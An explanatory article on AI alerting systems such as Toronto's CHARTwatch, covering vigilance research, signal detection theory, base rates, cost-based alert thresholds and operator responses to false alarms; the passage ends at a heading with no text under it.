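# AI systems that alert human operators to important events: trust and reliability requirements

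## What is an AI alerting agent?

An AI alerting agent is a system that continuously monitors data and determines when to alert a person to an event. The data may be patients' vital signs, camera images, network traffic or a record of another machine's activity. The alert goes to an operator, such as a nurse, security analyst, controller or guard, who decides how to respond.

In autumn 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced one such system, CHARTwatch, on its 78-bed general internal medicine ward, which has about 4,000 admissions a year. The software estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital or needing intensive care, and pages staff when that risk is high. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% fall in unanticipated deaths after the system was introduced, based on a non-randomised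 comparison.

### One patient, from data to action

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in detail. Suppose a patient's breathing quickens overnight. A nurse measures the breathing rate and enters it in the electronic record. Once an hour, a script pulls the list of patients on the ward, with each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. A statistical model turns these data into a score. It works in six-hour windows, accounts for the time since each value was last measured, and compares the current result with the patient's earlier ones, so that a worsening trend counts as well as a bad reading.

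The system then issues an alert if the patient's score is above a set threshold. The developers chose this threshold with clinicians, who recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one. The alert is a page to the phone that the patient's medical team carries day and night, and to the phone of the charge nurse, who runs the shift. It names the patient, gives the risk as "high" and links to a short protocol. The system sends no further page about that patient for 48 hours. This pause, called silencing, is meant to spare the staff repeated pages about someone they already know to be ill.

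Someone must then acknowledge the page, which means seeing it and taking on the case. Next, a doctor checks the warning against the patient's chart and condition. Finally, staff act on the warning. The Toronto protocol requires vital signs every four hours, which a doctor must order and a nurse must take. The results may lead to treatment, a move to the ICU or a conversation about palliative care.

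Kaiser Permanente runs a similar system in its 21 northern California hospitals, with dedicated remote nurses to check the alerts. A remote nurse first reviews the patient's chart and, if needed, contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who decides the next step with the bedside team, according to AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. When the programme expanded beyond its two pilot hospitals, its managers also removed the scores from ward clinicians' screens, according to *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020). The remote nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day per hospital, which is few enough for someone to read every chart. This arrangement spares ward staff some false alerts but adds another step that can fail.

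If any link in the chain fails, the whole chain fails. In Toronto, 56.5% of the patients who died or went to the ICU had at some point been in the high-risk group. By the winter of 2021–22, staff took the expected vital signs after an average of 74% of alerts, up from 65% in the first months. If staff responded equally often to true and false alerts, only about 42% of the deteriorating patients got both the warning and the planned response, even though the software was running 99.6% of the time. That estimate may be too high, because Pou-Prom and colleagues counted four sets of vital signs after an alert as enough, while a strict four-hour schedule would give six in a day.

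The data link is the easiest to overlook. Before launch, the hospital ran CHARTwatch on live data for months without paging anyone, a practice called silent testing. During the test, the laboratory changed how it measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the developers had to rescale the values. They dropped medications and nurses' notes from the model because of faulty database connections. Their historical records included a body temperature of 700 °C. Late entries cause less obvious errors, because a score cannot reflect a reading that is still on a nurse's notepad. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) links delayed and inconsistent records to the weak performance of common early warning scores, which often detect fewer than a quarter of events.

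### Alarms, advisers and systems that act alone

A bedside oxygen alarm also interrupts people, but it sounds whenever one reading crosses a fixed limit, regardless of the patient's history or blood tests. A risk calculator can take all of these into account, but only if a doctor thinks to open it. An alerting agent is meant for patients nobody is worried about yet. The same model can also provide information without interrupting anyone. Besides triggering pages, CHARTwatch's risk groups appear in the list doctors use to organise their teams and in an email that helps charge nurses assign experienced nurses to the sickest patients.

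A system that acts alone would itself move the patient or change the drug. Barry Norton, of the video-software company Milestone Systems, makes the same distinction for security control rooms, between AI that supports operators and AI that decides and acts independently. When the action is left to a person, a wrong alert takes up some attention and perhaps leads to an unnecessary examination, but a correct alert achieves nothing if nobody responds.

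Alerting systems use three main techniques. Fixed-rule monitors apply criteria that experts wrote. One example is NEWS2, the standard score for adult patients across NHS England, which is calculated from vital signs alone. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that NEWS2 produces many false positives. Trained classifiers, such as CHARTwatch and eCARTv5, learn from past cases which patterns precede trouble. eCARTv5 combines a large set of small decision trees (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). Language models can read notes, logs or, in some versions, video, and judge them against plain-language instructions.

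More elaborate techniques do not always perform better. Edelson (2024) compared six early warning scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCARTv5 ranked first, but NEWS, the simple rule-based predecessor of NEWS2, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI score. Edelson helped develop eCARTv5, so its first place warrants more caution than NEWS's result against the Epic score.

### Why people need help keeping watch

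During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory with a two-hour task and found the decline clearest after 30 minutes, although *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes later work in which it began within five. Watching is difficult partly because the events that matter are rare. They make up only 2% to 5% of events in a typical experiment, and Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that the share may be even lower at work.

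Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. In 1963 one pair of researchers concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, and another pair concluded that they become worse at telling signals from background. A third possibility is that for stretches of time they stop looking. An alert should help most in that last case, since it can bring back the person's attention.

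Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, gave 42 full-time CCTV operators a realistic task in which they watched a 90-minute video and reported four types of target behaviour. According to the thesis behind the study, Donald's *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*, the average operator found 9.95 of the 18 targets, or 55%, and raised 15.76 false alarms. Individual operators found between four and 17 targets. The averages probably overstate how well CCTV operators perform in general, because the researchers had already excluded a number of operators for excessive false alarms.

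The 42 operators as a group showed no vigilance decrement. They found an average of 3.50 targets in the first half-hour, 2.86 in the second and 3.60 in the third, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. They could see the time on their monitors, and Donald suggests that their performance may really have dipped and then rallied late. The decline appeared only when the researchers added 31 novices and divided the operators by their usual work. Novices got worse over time, and so did generalists, whose jobs relied heavily on audible alarms. Specialists, whose jobs meant searching for small and quick movements, held steady for an hour and then improved. The generalists also had less experience and less training in surveillance skills, so working with alarms may not be what caused their decline.

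As a group, the 42 working operators missed nearly half of what they were looking for, and did so from the start. Norton cites this result directly after describing the vigilance decrement, as if it were an example of it. Missing so much from the start is arguably a better reason to give operators help than a decline over time, since longer breaks would not fix it. Individuals also differ a good deal. Among the same 73 participants, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* found that almost a quarter disengaged within the first 30 minutes, while a third never visibly disengaged.

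Hospital staff check on patients at intervals, and patients can deteriorate between checks. *P-WIN deployment* describes a live test in a children's intensive care unit from January to April 2026, in which a trained model recalculated each patient's risk every 30 minutes. Of 99 critical events, such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube, the model flagged 73% between one and 24 hours ahead, while the clinicians' group discussions flagged 23%. The events came from 62 patients at a single hospital, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

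Operators who use an alerting agent still have to keep watch, and if warnings come often enough, reading them requires sustained attention over long periods. In network defence, analysts monitor consoles that collect security warnings, and *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* calls their capacity for sustained attention a bottleneck on the protection the software can give.

### Four outcomes and the terms for them

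Each monitored case ends in one of four ways. The counts below are estimates for 1,000 admissions to the Toronto ward, based on the live performance that Pou-Prom and colleagues report and the roughly 7% of patients there who die or move to the ICU.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| **System alerts** | Hit: about 40 | False alarm: about 115 |
| **System stays silent** | Miss: about 30 | Correct silence: about 815 |

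The base rate is the share of monitored cases in which the event occurs, here 70 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of events that trigger an alert, here 40 of 70 (57%), so the miss rate is 43%. Specificity is the share of non-events that trigger no alert, here 815 of 930 (88%), so the false alarm rate is 12%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, here 40 of 155 (26%).

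A patient's family has most reason to care about sensitivity, the share of real events that trigger an alert. The nurse who receives the alerts sees only the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are followed by a real event. PPV can be low even when specificity is fairly high, because far more patients are stable than deteriorating. On this ward there are nearly three false alarms for each correct alert, more than the two that clinicians had recommended. Some of those false alarms may be successes, because if an alert brings a doctor in time and the patient recovers on the ward, the case is counted as an alert with no event.

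An operator's compliance is acting as the system indicates when it alerts. One measure of it is the vital signs taken after a page. Many false alarms can reduce compliance, an effect called alert fatigue. Reliance is assuming that all is well when the system is silent. It is much harder to measure because it consists of checks that nobody made. In the table, 30 of the 845 patients without an alert deteriorate, so the absence of an alert lowers a patient's estimated risk from 7% to 3.6%. A nurse who treats silence as an all-clear is therefore relying on the system too much.

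### What the role demands

An alerting agent has to detect most of the events that matter while raising few false alarms. These demands conflict because lowering the alert threshold increases both detections and false alarms. The agent also has to be timely. Kaiser's system is designed to give its response teams 12 hours' notice. CHARTwatch runs hourly, but when a data transfer fails it can use readings up to three hours old, which is tolerable if a patient is declining slowly but useless if the decline is sudden.

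The message must be clear to someone busy with another patient, so the Toronto developers reduced the score to high, medium or low risk. The system must also be resilient, and in particular it must not fail silently, meaning that alerts stop without anyone being notified. CHARTwatch was down for 52.5 hours in its first 584 days, and 32.5 of those hours were unplanned. It sent no alerts on 56 of those days, so staff could not have told an outage from a quiet day by the phone alone. Automatic emails therefore warn the project team when a script fails, and the team has messages ready to send to the ward.

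The last requirement is accountability, which means someone must be answerable for each step in the process. In Toronto, a committee of doctors, nurses and data specialists reviewed the system's performance weekly at first and later monthly. Responsibility for individual alerts must be just as clear, so if a page goes to both the medical team and the charge nurse, there needs to be a rule about which of them has to answer it.

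## When should the system alert, and when should it stay silent?

The clinicians who helped set CHARTwatch's threshold in Toronto recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one. That is a sensible start, but it doesn't explain why two should be better than one or ten. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, offers a way to answer that question.

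### Two groups of scores that overlap

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with an eye test for glaucoma. In its made-up example, pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma. Only healthy eyes have readings below 10, and only diseased eyes have readings above 40, but a reading from 10 to 40 could come from either. If a doctor treats 30 and above as positive, the test misses some diseased eyes and wrongly flags some healthy ones. Lowering the cutoff to 20 catches more of the diseased eyes but also wrongly flags more of the healthy ones.

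Better data can shrink the overlap but rarely removes it. CREATE (2022), a homeland security research centre that has studied air passenger screening, holds that the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the system never alerts, to the top right, where it always does. Swets and colleagues give a hypothetical example from breast screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5%, they catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they catch 95 cancers and wrongly flag 50 healthy women. Although these rates differ widely, the two results lie on almost the same curve. Assuming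 that the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two groups are 1.68 standard deviations apart when calculated from the first result and 1.64 when calculated from the second.

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen case with the event a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The area is a fair way to compare two detectors on the same cases. But it covers all thresholds at once, so a nurse cannot use it to work out how many alerts to expect on a shift or how many of them will be true.

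### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

A better detector has a higher curve, so its user can have more hits, fewer false alarms or some of each. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment by a research team that included Swets. General radiologists read a set of mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a probability of cancer that a statistical rule calculated from their ratings. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false alarm rate of 20%, that meant catching 80% of the cancers instead of 67%. The radiologists could instead have kept catching 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%.

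US tornado warnings show the effects of both better detection and a lower warning threshold. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined every warning from 1986 to 2016. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to nearly 70%, while the share of warnings that were false slowly fell. Moving a threshold cannot improve both figures, so detection must have improved. Brooks and Correia think a new radar network was the most likely reason for the early gains. Forecasters also seem to have lowered their threshold in the late 1990s, which accounts for some of the rise in advance warnings.

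After the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, there were calls for fewer false alarms. From 2012 the share of false warnings dropped, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning also dropped, from 70% in 2011 to about half in 2013–16. Forecasters' underlying skill hardly changed. Brooks and Correia infer from the pattern of results that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which moved them back down the same curve. At that point on the curve, each percentage-point reduction in the share of false warnings lowered detection by roughly two points. A shorter default warning period, introduced at about the same time, also contributed to the fall. Brooks and Correia know of no work estimating how much harm each kind of error does. Without such an estimate, it is hard to say whether the change benefited the public.

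Software at least applies the same threshold every time, which people often don't. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens, some of them cracked, to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them. The false alarm rates of the 121 technicians who used ultrasound ranged from zero to almost 100%. Swets and colleagues found no sign in the later literature that anyone had responded by setting a common threshold.

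### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Bayes' rule shows how a detector's positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate. The share of all cases that produce a true alert is the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. The share that produce a false alert is one minus the base rate, multiplied by the false alarm rate. PPV is the true alerts divided by all alerts:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

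In 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, there are 100 events and 9,900 non-events. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 90 of the events and also raises an alert for 5% of the non-events, or 495. Of its 585 alerts, 90 are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 15%. If the event were a hundred times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, the same detector would still raise about 500 false alarms, but there would be only one event to find, and PPV would fall to about 0.2%.

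The same rule is easier to use with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of an event by sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 90% over 5%, or 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they rise only to 18:9,999, so almost all alerts are still false. For half the alerts to be true at that base rate, the factor would have to be about 10,000. With sensitivity still at 90%, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.009%.

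So a PPV measured in one place does not carry over to another. If only 1% of patients on the Toronto ward deteriorated, instead of about 7%, CHARTwatch's PPV would drop from 26% to below 5% with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. Swets and colleagues describe how the makers of HIV tests set thresholds when laboratories were using the tests to screen donated blood, and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, even though the number of infected people per 100,000 ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Among one company's employees, with a base rate of 0.3%, six out of seven people with positive results were uninfected, even after a second, confirmatory test.

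A system's reported accuracy also depends on what counts as a case. The Toronto figures count each admission once, but the system calculates a new score every hour, so a patient who stays five days gets 120 scores. If each score had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the scores were independent, 70% of healthy five-day patients would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower because real scores for the same patient resemble each other. Still, a system with 99% specificity per score would raise many more false alarms than one with 99% specificity per patient.

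### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security has some of the lowest base rates. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines what this means for software that detects intruders, using a hypothetical site with a few dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 1 record in 50,000.

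Even with a perfect detection rate, the false alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of alerts to be true. With the same false alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of true alerts is 58%. Effort should go into reducing false alarms, because raising detection from 70% to 100% increases that share by only eight points, while cutting the false alarm rate by another factor of ten, with detection left at 70%, would raise it to 93%. Axelsson concludes that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

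Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day, which is easy to handle. At 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real intrusions, so at most about 2% of the alerts are true. One security officer might have time to check 100 alerts a day, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep checking them.

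An operator cannot take a long run of correct silences as evidence that the system is working. In this setting, nearly every record without an alert is harmless, whatever the quality of the detector. Even a broken detector that never alerted would be correct on 99.998% of records.

Axelsson acknowledges that his argument depends on uncertain inputs. The base rate is his own estimate. He had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he used research on power stations and paper mills. He treats all intrusions as equally hard to detect. He also notes that someone using a stolen identity may leave traces in far more than ten records, which gives the software more chances to catch them. When he compared the requirement with published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few came close to meeting it. Those test results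 are now more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic still applies, and Axelsson expected the base rate to fall further as faster computers produced more logs. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits the argument and recommends that researchers study false alarms as closely as correct detections.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

A low PPV does not by itself show that a system alerts too often, because that also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If a smoke alarm were right one time in ten, most people would still want to hear it, since missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

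Let p be the probability of the event, given everything the system knows about the case. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the system alerts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

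Alert when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert when the probability of an event is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, but they don't have to put a price on a life, because only the ratio matters.

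Swets and colleagues give an older version of the rule that applies to the raw evidence instead of the probability. It says to alert when the evidence is at least this many times more likely to come from an event than from a non-event:

[(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (C_FA / C_miss)

Their full formula adds the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the matching error. The two versions agree because p already takes the base rate into account. With a cost ratio of 50, the evidence must favour an event by a factor of about 2 when the base rate is 1%, and by a factor of about 200 when it is 1 in 10,000. A hospital that moves a system to a ward where events are rarer can therefore keep the 2% rule only if someone recalculates the probabilities. If the system uses a fixed cutoff on a raw score, the hospital has to change the cutoff.

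The table applies this to the detector from the earlier example, over 10,000 cases. Each false alarm has a weight of 1, and each miss has a weight of 50. The last row assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Events in 10,000 cases | Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alerts | PPV | Total cost | Cost of never alerting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Original | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 995 | 5,000 |
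| 1 | Original | 90% | 5% | about 500 | 0.2% | 505 | 50 |
| 1 | Reset by the cost rule | 36% | 0.05% | about 6 | 6% | 37 | 50 |

The system is well worth having when there are 100 events, even though 85% of its alerts are false. When there is only one event, keeping the same threshold costs ten times as much as having no system. Resetting the threshold makes the system slightly useful again, but it then misses nearly two thirds of events. No other threshold would do better at this base rate and these costs.

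The rule applies to the least certain alert the system sends, whereas PPV is an average over all alerts. In the first row, alerts are 15% likely to be true on average, but the weakest is only about 2% likely. Clinicians who ask for two false alerts per true one are setting the average, and may not realise how doubtful the weakest alerts are or how harmful they have implied a miss is.

Standard formulas can also hide such a judgement. Youden's J, a popular one, picks the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, without mentioning costs. The expected-cost formula in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* implies that this threshold minimizes expected cost only when the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm equals the ratio of non-events to events. Using Youden's J therefore means treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm at a base rate of 1%, and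 9,999 times worse at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What the cost rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the cases given a 2% risk have the event. If a model trained at a hospital with much sicker patients gives a 4% risk to patients whose true risk is 1%, it will send alerts about them that do more harm than good on average. A model can rank patients well and still make this mistake, so a high area under the ROC curve does not rule it out.

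It also requires the costs to be known. C_miss should include only the harm that an alert could have prevented, which is zero if no treatment exists or the warning comes too late. Costs also vary between cases and change over time. Swets and colleagues mention that a less invasive needle biopsy made false alarms in breast screening less harmful, and that doctors may have lowered their thresholds as a result.

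Finally, the rule assumes that the operator responds to every alert. If the operator acts on only a fraction q of them, and each false alarm does as much harm as before, the threshold becomes C_FA / (C_FA + q × C_miss). In Toronto, staff took the expected vital signs after 74% of alerts, which would raise a 2% threshold only slightly, to 2.6%. The correction would be larger if q fell as false alarms accumulated. Operators who have had too many may stop responding, and each false alarm would then make later misses more likely.

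Adding up the harm from false alarms and misses doesn't show who bears it. On a hospital ward, false alarms take up nurses' time, while misses harm patients. In airport screening, a false alarm means an extra search for one passenger, but a miss endangers everyone aboard. When HIV tests were used only on donated blood, a false alarm wasted a pint of blood. Once they were used on people, a false alarm frightened someone, and Swets and colleagues point out that the consequences could last a lifetime if an insurer had ordered the test. Whoever sets the alert threshold may bear neither kind of harm. A software company that fears being blamed for a miss has a strong reason to set the threshold low, since the extra false alarms take up other people's time. This is a good argument for including both affected groups when the relative weight of misses and false alarms is chosen, or at least for writing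 that weight down where they can dispute it.

### The cost of interrupting someone

An interruption is more disruptive at some moments than at others, and an operator who misses an alert may discover the problem anyway a little later. The discussion so far has left out both facts. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) includes them in a rule for computer notifications.

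The system first estimates how much harm an interruption would do now. It cannot be sure what the person is doing, so it uses the calendar, the keyboard and the sound in the room to estimate the probability of each activity, such as writing, chatting or sitting in a meeting. It multiplies each probability by the harm of an interruption during that activity and adds up the results. It then estimates how likely the message is to be urgent and how much value the message loses for every minute it goes unread. The value of an alert is the loss it prevents between now and when the person would have looked anyway. If that value is greater than the expected harm of interrupting, the system should alert.

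Suppose a message has a 30% chance of being urgent. An urgent message loses 2 units of value for each minute it goes unread and a routine one loses 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.67 units a minute. The recipient will next check messages in 20 minutes, so an alert now would save 13.4 units. An interruption loses 20 units if the recipient is concentrating and 5 if not. There is a 60% chance that the recipient is concentrating, which makes the expected loss from interrupting 14 units. That is more than the alert would save, so the system should wait. If the recipient were not going to check for 30 minutes, an alert would save 20.1 units and the system should send it.

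The same message can therefore be worth an alert in one place and not in another. An alert adds little for a nurse who sits beside a single patient and will notice trouble within minutes, but much more for a nurse who visits every four hours. Horvitz and colleagues also show why grouping messages helps. One alert with three messages provides the value of all three with a single, slightly longer interruption, although adding up their values overstates the benefit if all three concern the same thing.

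The evidence for the method is thin. One of the inventors rated 200 of his own emails over three days, and his ratings correlated at 0.9 with the system's estimates of urgency. This is encouraging, but it tests only the urgency estimates, on one person who knew the system well. The attention estimates and the final decision to interrupt were still at the prototype stage. The worked example also assumes that losses grow steadily, whereas a patient's condition may hold for hours and then collapse. Horvitz and colleagues allow for uneven losses in principle, but someone would have to specify how the losses change over time. People also differ in how much interruptions bother them. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey of phone users in which some did not mind interruptions at work and others found them a serious disruption. The survey's researchers concluded that such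 systems need to learn about each user.

### When there are more alerts than anyone can check

Suppose the 10,000 cases in the first row of the table all arrive on one day. The system raises 585 alerts, and at ten minutes each, checking them takes more than 97 hours. If the staff only have time to check 100, the threshold has to rise until about 100 cases a day are above it, even though the cost rule justifies nearly six times as many alerts.

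Under the same bell-curve assumption, this cuts sensitivity from 90% to about 61% and raises PPV from 15% to about 61%. Staff would probably find the system much improved, since most alerts would now be true, but missed events would rise from 10 a day to 39. The weakest alert still sent would have about a 25% chance of being true, far above the 2% at which checking is worthwhile. At a cost ratio of 50, one more check would save about as much as 12 false alarms cost. A manager can compare that saving with the cost of hiring someone.

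When capacity and costs imply different thresholds, the system should use the higher one. If the cost rule produces only 60 alerts and staff could check 100, the system should still send only 60, because the other 40 would not be worth checking.

Several medical sources now recommend planning of this kind. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, sets the risk threshold from the number of alerts that staff want to handle, arguing that the usual method leaves out resources. Because doctors may act without an alert, it also credits the model only with what routine care would have missed. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends tying thresholds to intensive care beds and staffing, and testing how the best threshold shifts when these run short. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme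 whose developers show the clinical team the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds in a table. The team then chooses a threshold based partly on what it can manage. This seems better than asking clinicians for an acceptable ratio in the abstract, because they can see how many events each choice would miss.

An outbreak can also put more patients at high risk than staff can handle. If the system always sends the 100 highest-risk cases, the workload stays predictable, but the risk cutoff rises, so some patients who would normally trigger an alert no longer do. With a fixed cutoff, the number of alerts grows and staff fall behind. A hospital can choose either method, but it needs a plan for the cases left over, such as calling in extra staff once the queue passes a certain length.

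### Waiting for more data

When the evidence is unclear, a system can also wait for more readings. These usually separate events from non-events more clearly, so waiting can reduce both false alarms and misses at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. However, waiting shortens the lead time, the interval between the alert and the event.

Waiting for more readings can greatly improve detection. Suppose a single hourly reading separates deteriorating patients from stable ones by 1.5 standard deviations. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, the system catches 44% of the deteriorating patients. Averaging four independent readings doubles the separation to 3 standard deviations, and the system catches 91%, but the extra readings take three hours. Real readings from one patient are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, and a deteriorating patient may need treatment sooner.

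Sedated patients sometimes stop breathing for short periods. Some monitors alert the nurse after about 15 seconds without a breath, which gives the nurse more time but also flags many pauses that would have ended by themselves. Others wait until the pause has lasted more than 30 seconds, when it is clearly a long one. *Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation* describes a model trained to predict at 15 seconds whether the pause will last beyond 30, with the aim of keeping the early warning without all its false alarms. The paper evaluates the model by net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus the number of false ones, weighted by how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss. In the first row of the table, a false alarm has a fiftieth of the weight of a miss, so 495 false alarms cancel out about 10 of the 90 true alerts, leaving about 80.

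A system can also use two thresholds, alerting at once above the upper one, staying silent below the lower one, and collecting more information in between. Swets and colleagues describe law schools that admit most applicants above one score, reject most below another, and read the files in the middle more closely. For a patient in the middle band, the system might request a repeat blood test or have vital signs checked sooner than scheduled, either of which costs less than calling a doctor.

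Raising an alert threshold can reduce lead time even if nobody intends to delay alerts, because evidence builds up as an event approaches and takes longer to reach a higher threshold. In a student analysis of tornado warnings, Chatwin and colleagues suggest that forecasters under pressure to avoid false alarms may wait until they are more confident. Brooks and Correia found that the average lead time for tornadoes warned in advance fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–16, although a shortening of the periods that warnings covered also contributed.

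Brooks and Correia cite earlier research suggesting that longer lead times reduce deaths up to about 15 minutes, with little or no further benefit after that. If that is right, losing those three minutes may have done limited harm to people whose warnings were near the average. The greater harm would have been to people in the path of the additional tornadoes that arrived with no advance warning.

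## How do false alarms and misses change what operators do?

The cost rule for setting a threshold treats the operator's response rate as fixed. In practice, operators notice a system's errors and adjust to them, so the threshold also affects how they respond to the next alert and how closely they watch when there is no alert.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance with a warning from reliance on it. The example is a cockpit warning about carburettor ice, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies on it by taking no precautions while it stays off. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested this distinction, after finding that people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its information was valid.

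A rational operator's compliance would depend on PPV, and their reliance on the share of silences that are correct. On the Toronto ward these were about 26% and 96%, so a nurse there has good reason to doubt any single alert and much less reason to doubt a silence. False alarms should therefore lower only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Reliance is hard to measure directly, but an operator who doesn't trust the system to catch every important event keeps checking the raw data and has less attention left for other work. Experimenters therefore often give people a second task and measure how well they do it while no alert is sounding.

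### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about the loss of compliance in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, then cancelled it. When he repeated the threat, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. These signs indicate how seriously people take a warning, but not whether they act on it.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports that people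 who respond in this all-or-none way have explained it as the best way to keep their attention on the main task.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and the operator responds to a random 75%, the operator makes the right decision for 62.5% of alarms (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Responding to every alarm would be right for 75%. The harm is far greater when misses have serious consequences. If 25% of alarms are true, an operator who uses this strategy ignores three quarters of the real events the system detected.

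The staff in Toronto responded much more often than this. Only about a quarter of CHARTwatch's alerts were true, but staff took the expected vital signs after 74% of all alerts. They had a written protocol, a committee that reviewed the results, and patients who might die. So staff can respond to most alerts even when most are false, although results from one ward aren't enough to tell which of these factors raised the response rate.

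A single false alarm can slow an operator's response if it comes first. Weibull and colleagues put 80 drivers in a simulator and sent each of them three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. One alert was false, and it came first for some drivers and second for the others. At the first real emergency vehicle, drivers who had already had a false alert delayed it by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers who had not. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, and the order no longer made a detectable difference.

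The drivers' response recovered after one correct alert, at least over half an hour in a simulator. With a new system, operators' response may have few chances to recover if real events are rare, because the next ten alerts may also be false. This is a practical reason to test a system silently first, as was done with CHARTwatch, so that developers can find early errors before the staff do.

### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

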